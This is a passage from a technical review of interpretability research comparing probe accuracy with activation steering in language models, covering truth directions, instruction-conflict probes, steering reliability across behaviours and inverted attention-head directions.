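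For the edits, they showed the model two labelled translations and then a third statement, followed by "This statement is:". They added the direction to the activations around the end of that third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They measured $PD$, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements the normalised indirect effect is

$$\frac{PD_{\text{false, edited}} - PD_{\text{false}}}{PD_{\text{true}} - PD_{\text{false}}}.$$

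A value of 0 means that the edit had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. For true statements, 1 means that the model labelled them "FALSE" as confidently as it labelled false ones. Each cell in the table gives the value for false statements first, then the value for true ones.

| Direction built from | Class means, 13B | Logistic, 13B | Class means, 70B | Logistic, 70B |
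|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

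In the 13-billion-parameter model, changing activations along the class-mean direction from city statements had about five times the effect of changing them along the logistic direction from the same statements. The test statements were about Spanish words, so the class-mean direction can't be specific to geography. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions had nearly the same effect, and the logistic direction did slightly better on true statements about Spanish words.

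Part of the gap at 13 billion parameters comes from the lengths of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the probe's score for the average true one. For class means, this edit is $\delta$. For logistic weights at an angle $\varphi$ to $\delta$, the edit is $\cos\varphi$ times as long. If the model's readout lies along $\delta$, the logistic edit moves the readout $\cos^2\varphi$ times as far as the class-mean edit does. An angle of about 65 degrees would produce a ratio of 0.18, close to the observed ratios of 0.17 and 0.21.

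The comparison still shows that an edit large enough to change the logistic probe's prediction is too small to change the model's output. It doesn't show how edits of equal length along the two directions would compare, or that a longer edit along the logistic direction would fail to change the output.

Higher accuracy also did not always come with stronger steering within a single method. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but cut the class-mean direction's effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. In that model, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false statements along opposite directions, so much of the difference cancels in the average, and the change made to the activations may have been smaller. This can't fully explain the results, because adding negated city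 statements increased the effect.

### A direction for likely text

The last row of the table fits least well with the claim that these experiments found a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark built the direction in that row from nonfactual text without truth labels, in which the final token was either the model's most likely continuation or its hundredth most likely. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding this class-mean direction had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, nearly as large as the 0.77 for the direction built from city statements. On true statements, its effect was 0.54, compared with 0.90 for the city direction.

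Truth and likelihood are hard to separate on plain Spanish translations, where the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns it is 0.95. A model that answered "TRUE" to every plausible statement would behave much like one that classified statements by truth, and both directions would steer it.

The transfer tests are better evidence that the direction captures more than likelihood, because probes built on likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely. But those tests measure what a probe can decode, not whether changing the activations changes the output. The edits cover only plain translations, where explanations based on truth and on likelihood predict similar results. Negated translations would better separate the two explanations, since their true versions are usually the less likely ones.

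The edits are therefore evidence that changing activations along a direction learned from one topic changes the model's true-or-false labels on another, but they are much weaker evidence for calling that direction "truth".

### Conflicting instructions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a much larger gap between decoding and steering. They asked whether Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last prompt token predicts whether the model will follow the system's instruction or the user's conflicting one.

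At their best layers, the class-mean probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, the logistic probe 0.92 and the covariance-corrected probe 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the styles of the two messages and which instruction was in the system message reached 0.80. The class-mean probe improved on this baseline by only 1 percentage point, compared with 17 for the corrected probe.

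That baseline may be too weak. It adds up separate effects for each piece of information, so it can't learn that the system's instruction prevails in a particular conflict when it specifies JSON but not when it specifies plain text. A baseline that included combined effects could close some of the gap without access to activations.

The 0.97 also needs checking because it could be a score on training data. The study reports using 5,000 points for its logistic fit, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. A corrected probe scored on its own 5,000 training points would get about 98% even with random labels. The paper mentions five-fold cross-validation only for the logistic probe, but its shuffled-label control scored between 0.494 and 0.498, which is possible only on held-out data. If the real labels went through the same procedure, 0.97 is a held-out score too.

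That score is for familiar conflicts, though. The folds were balanced by outcome, with no mention of holding out any conflict or task from training. In two other models, corrected probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained and tested on the same category averaged 0.68 and 0.65, far below the 0.95 and 0.93 for all conflicts together. Smaller training sets may explain some of that drop, but the results don't suggest that one direction for "the system wins" works across all categories.

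The three estimators also gave different directions. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the class-mean and corrected directions, 0.069 between the class-mean and logistic directions, and 0.296 between the logistic and corrected directions. The first value is barely above the cosine between two random directions. A cosine that low requires the largest variance in the estimated covariance matrix to be at least 8,000 times the smallest, so the correction must put most of its weight on directions in which activations barely vary.

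Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering at layer 12 on four pairs of conflicting instructions: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested each pair with either instruction in the system message, which gave eight cases with 96 samples each. They excluded broken text from the score because in one setting 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, and some of these still counted as following the system message.

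| Direction added at layer 12 | Share following the system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Covariance-corrected | 0.156 |
| Logistic, one conflict (strength 5) | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four logistic directions (strength 5) | 0.395 |
| Average of the four logistic directions (strength 7) | 0.530 |

The corrected direction separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts, but steering with it had no clear effect beyond adding refusals and repetition. This is consistent with the correction giving more weight to low-variance directions. Those directions help a classifier cancel noise, but a large change along them produces activations unlike any the model normally computes.

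Averaging the directions worked better than using any single one, probably because a direction from one conflict captures both what the conflicts share and features specific to that conflict, such as JSON formatting. The results are evidence against choosing a direction by accuracy, but not against class means, because the study did not steer with the plain class-mean direction.

Even the 0.530 is hard to interpret. In the conflict between JSON and plain English, the model followed the system 85% of the time when the system asked for plain English and almost never when the system asked for JSON. A direction that favoured plain English would have the same effect. The tense conflict was equally one-sided, and some of its results were an artefact, because the checker looked for missing past-tense verbs and so accepted replies in the future tense. But in the list and greeting conflicts, the model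 moved towards following the system whichever of the two instructions the system gave, which a preference for one format can't explain.

*Who is In Charge?*, an earlier study of instruction conflicts, reports a similarly ambiguous result. Its steering vectors made the model follow both system and user instructions more.

### Which behaviours steer well

Outcomes also vary within a single behaviour. Braun computed class-mean directions from 250 pairs for each of the 36 datasets in the convergence test, then added each direction to Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations for 500 new questions and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour.

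Adding the vector raised the score on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. Braun and colleagues report that this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the score were a fixed linear function of the activations, adding the same vector would raise it by the same amount on every question. The decreases show that Belrose's assumption is at best a rough approximation here.

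The agreement between individual differences, which Braun measured by their average cosine with the class-mean direction, predicts how well changing activations along that direction works. So does separability along the direction, which is the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in within-class standard deviations.

Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Both measures take little compute, so they are useful for spotting likely weak or reversed effects before running a steering experiment, although these results come from one model and one question format.

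The link with effect size may partly reflect longer edits. Braun added the full class-mean difference each time, without scaling it to a common length. The datasets that steered best also had larger individual differences that pointed in more similar directions, so their average was longer. Edit length is a less plausible explanation for the reversals, since lengthening an edit should not by itself correct a reversed effect.

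Braun repeated the separability test with corrected and logistic directions. Even on datasets where steering worked badly, these directions separated the two kinds of answer with little or no overlap. This separation was almost guaranteed, because Braun fitted and scored the directions on the same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

Braun tried seven prompt formats for building the vectors, some with added instructions or worked examples, but changing the format hardly helped. All seven raised the average preference and none was clearly best, even though the cosines between the resulting directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Changing the output with one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single direction for the behaviour.

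### Directions that detect one way and steer the other

Changing activations along a direction can also reliably shift the output the opposite way from what was expected. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied class-mean directions in the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They tested five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

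They steered heads whose class-mean scores separated the classes well, usually with an AUROC above 0.85, and tried more than 40 strengths on each. In some heads, adding the direction consistently made the concept less likely. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it they added, the fewer wealth-seeking answers the model chose.

For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues picked the three strongest inverted directions and the three strongest regular ones on validation data, then measured them again on test data. The 45 inverted directions show that the effect is repeatable, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because the researchers chose equal numbers of inverted and regular directions.

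These results are compatible with Belrose's theorem, even for a linear model, because the theorem applies to an edit of everything the readout uses, and a single head is only part of that. Suppose a concept raises the outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two heads by 1 each, so that both heads detect it, and the rest of the model computes $3h_1 - h_2$. Adding the full class-mean difference, $(1, 1)$, raises the result by 2, as the theorem requires, but adding the difference in the second head alone lowers it by 1.

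Torop and colleagues could often predict the sign without generating any text. They steered one head and checked whether the class-mean scores of later heads rose or fell. This check distinguished inverted from regular directions with an AUROC of 0.91, and using only the sign of the score change was right 82% of the time. They then added the check to a standard method that steers the most accurate heads together, and reversed the edit in every head whose steering lowered the later scores. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. They regard the response of later heads as a diagnostic and don't claim that it explains the inversion.

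A truth probe can owe much of its score to features that hardly affect the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They compared the features best aligned with an existing truth probe with those that most affected the output, and the two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features that were in both sets flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equal number of features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

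### What a successful edit shows

When steering along the direction changes the output, some later computation responds to the edited activation, which a probe alone cannot show. But a large enough change in almost any direction can alter a model's behaviour, so the natural control is to steer with a random vector of the same length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why comparison with a random direction matters. The study steered an OLMo model towards and away from a category of story events labelled SOCIAL. At the highest strength, steering along a random direction lowered the share of SOCIAL outputs by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with the random direction, the probe's direction raised the share by 33.9 points when added and lowered it by 24.9 when subtracted. An effect that reverses with the sign and is much larger than the random one is hard to attribute to general disruption,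 though the study tried only one random direction.

Even if changing activations along the direction changes the output, the direction may not represent the intended concept. The best evidence that it does comes from comparing it with rivals, such as the direction for likely text, and from test cases where the intended concept and the rival predict different outputs. The change in output also doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction, because an edit can push activations far outside their usual range. The evidence for normal use is stronger when edits stay within the range seen in ordinary text, or when removing the direction changes the output.

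### What a failed edit shows

A failed edit shows that a change of a certain size at a certain place did not alter the measured output. The model may still use the property. It could store a second copy elsewhere, use the property nonlinearly or respond only to a larger change.

The steering test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) has two of these problems. A linear probe recovered whether a statement was true with perfect accuracy, even in a context where the model never answered truthfully. Steering along the probe's direction at four strengths produced no orderly change over 1,000 episodes per condition. But the strongest edit was at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. The model also started from a truthful-answer rate of zero, so the test could detect only an increase.

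The effect of steering also depends on the layer, and probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered speech-recognition models with class-mean directions for speakers' sex and age. For sex in the model Whisper, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering benefit was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer index 9, but steering worked best at index 23. For age in the model HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent.

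When the direction is estimated from few examples, an edit along it may also fail to change the output because the estimate is far from the true direction and most of the edit is noise. Before concluding that a model does not use a property, a researcher should estimate the angle between the two directions, try a range of edit strengths and layers, and check that the same procedure changes the output for a property the model is known to use.
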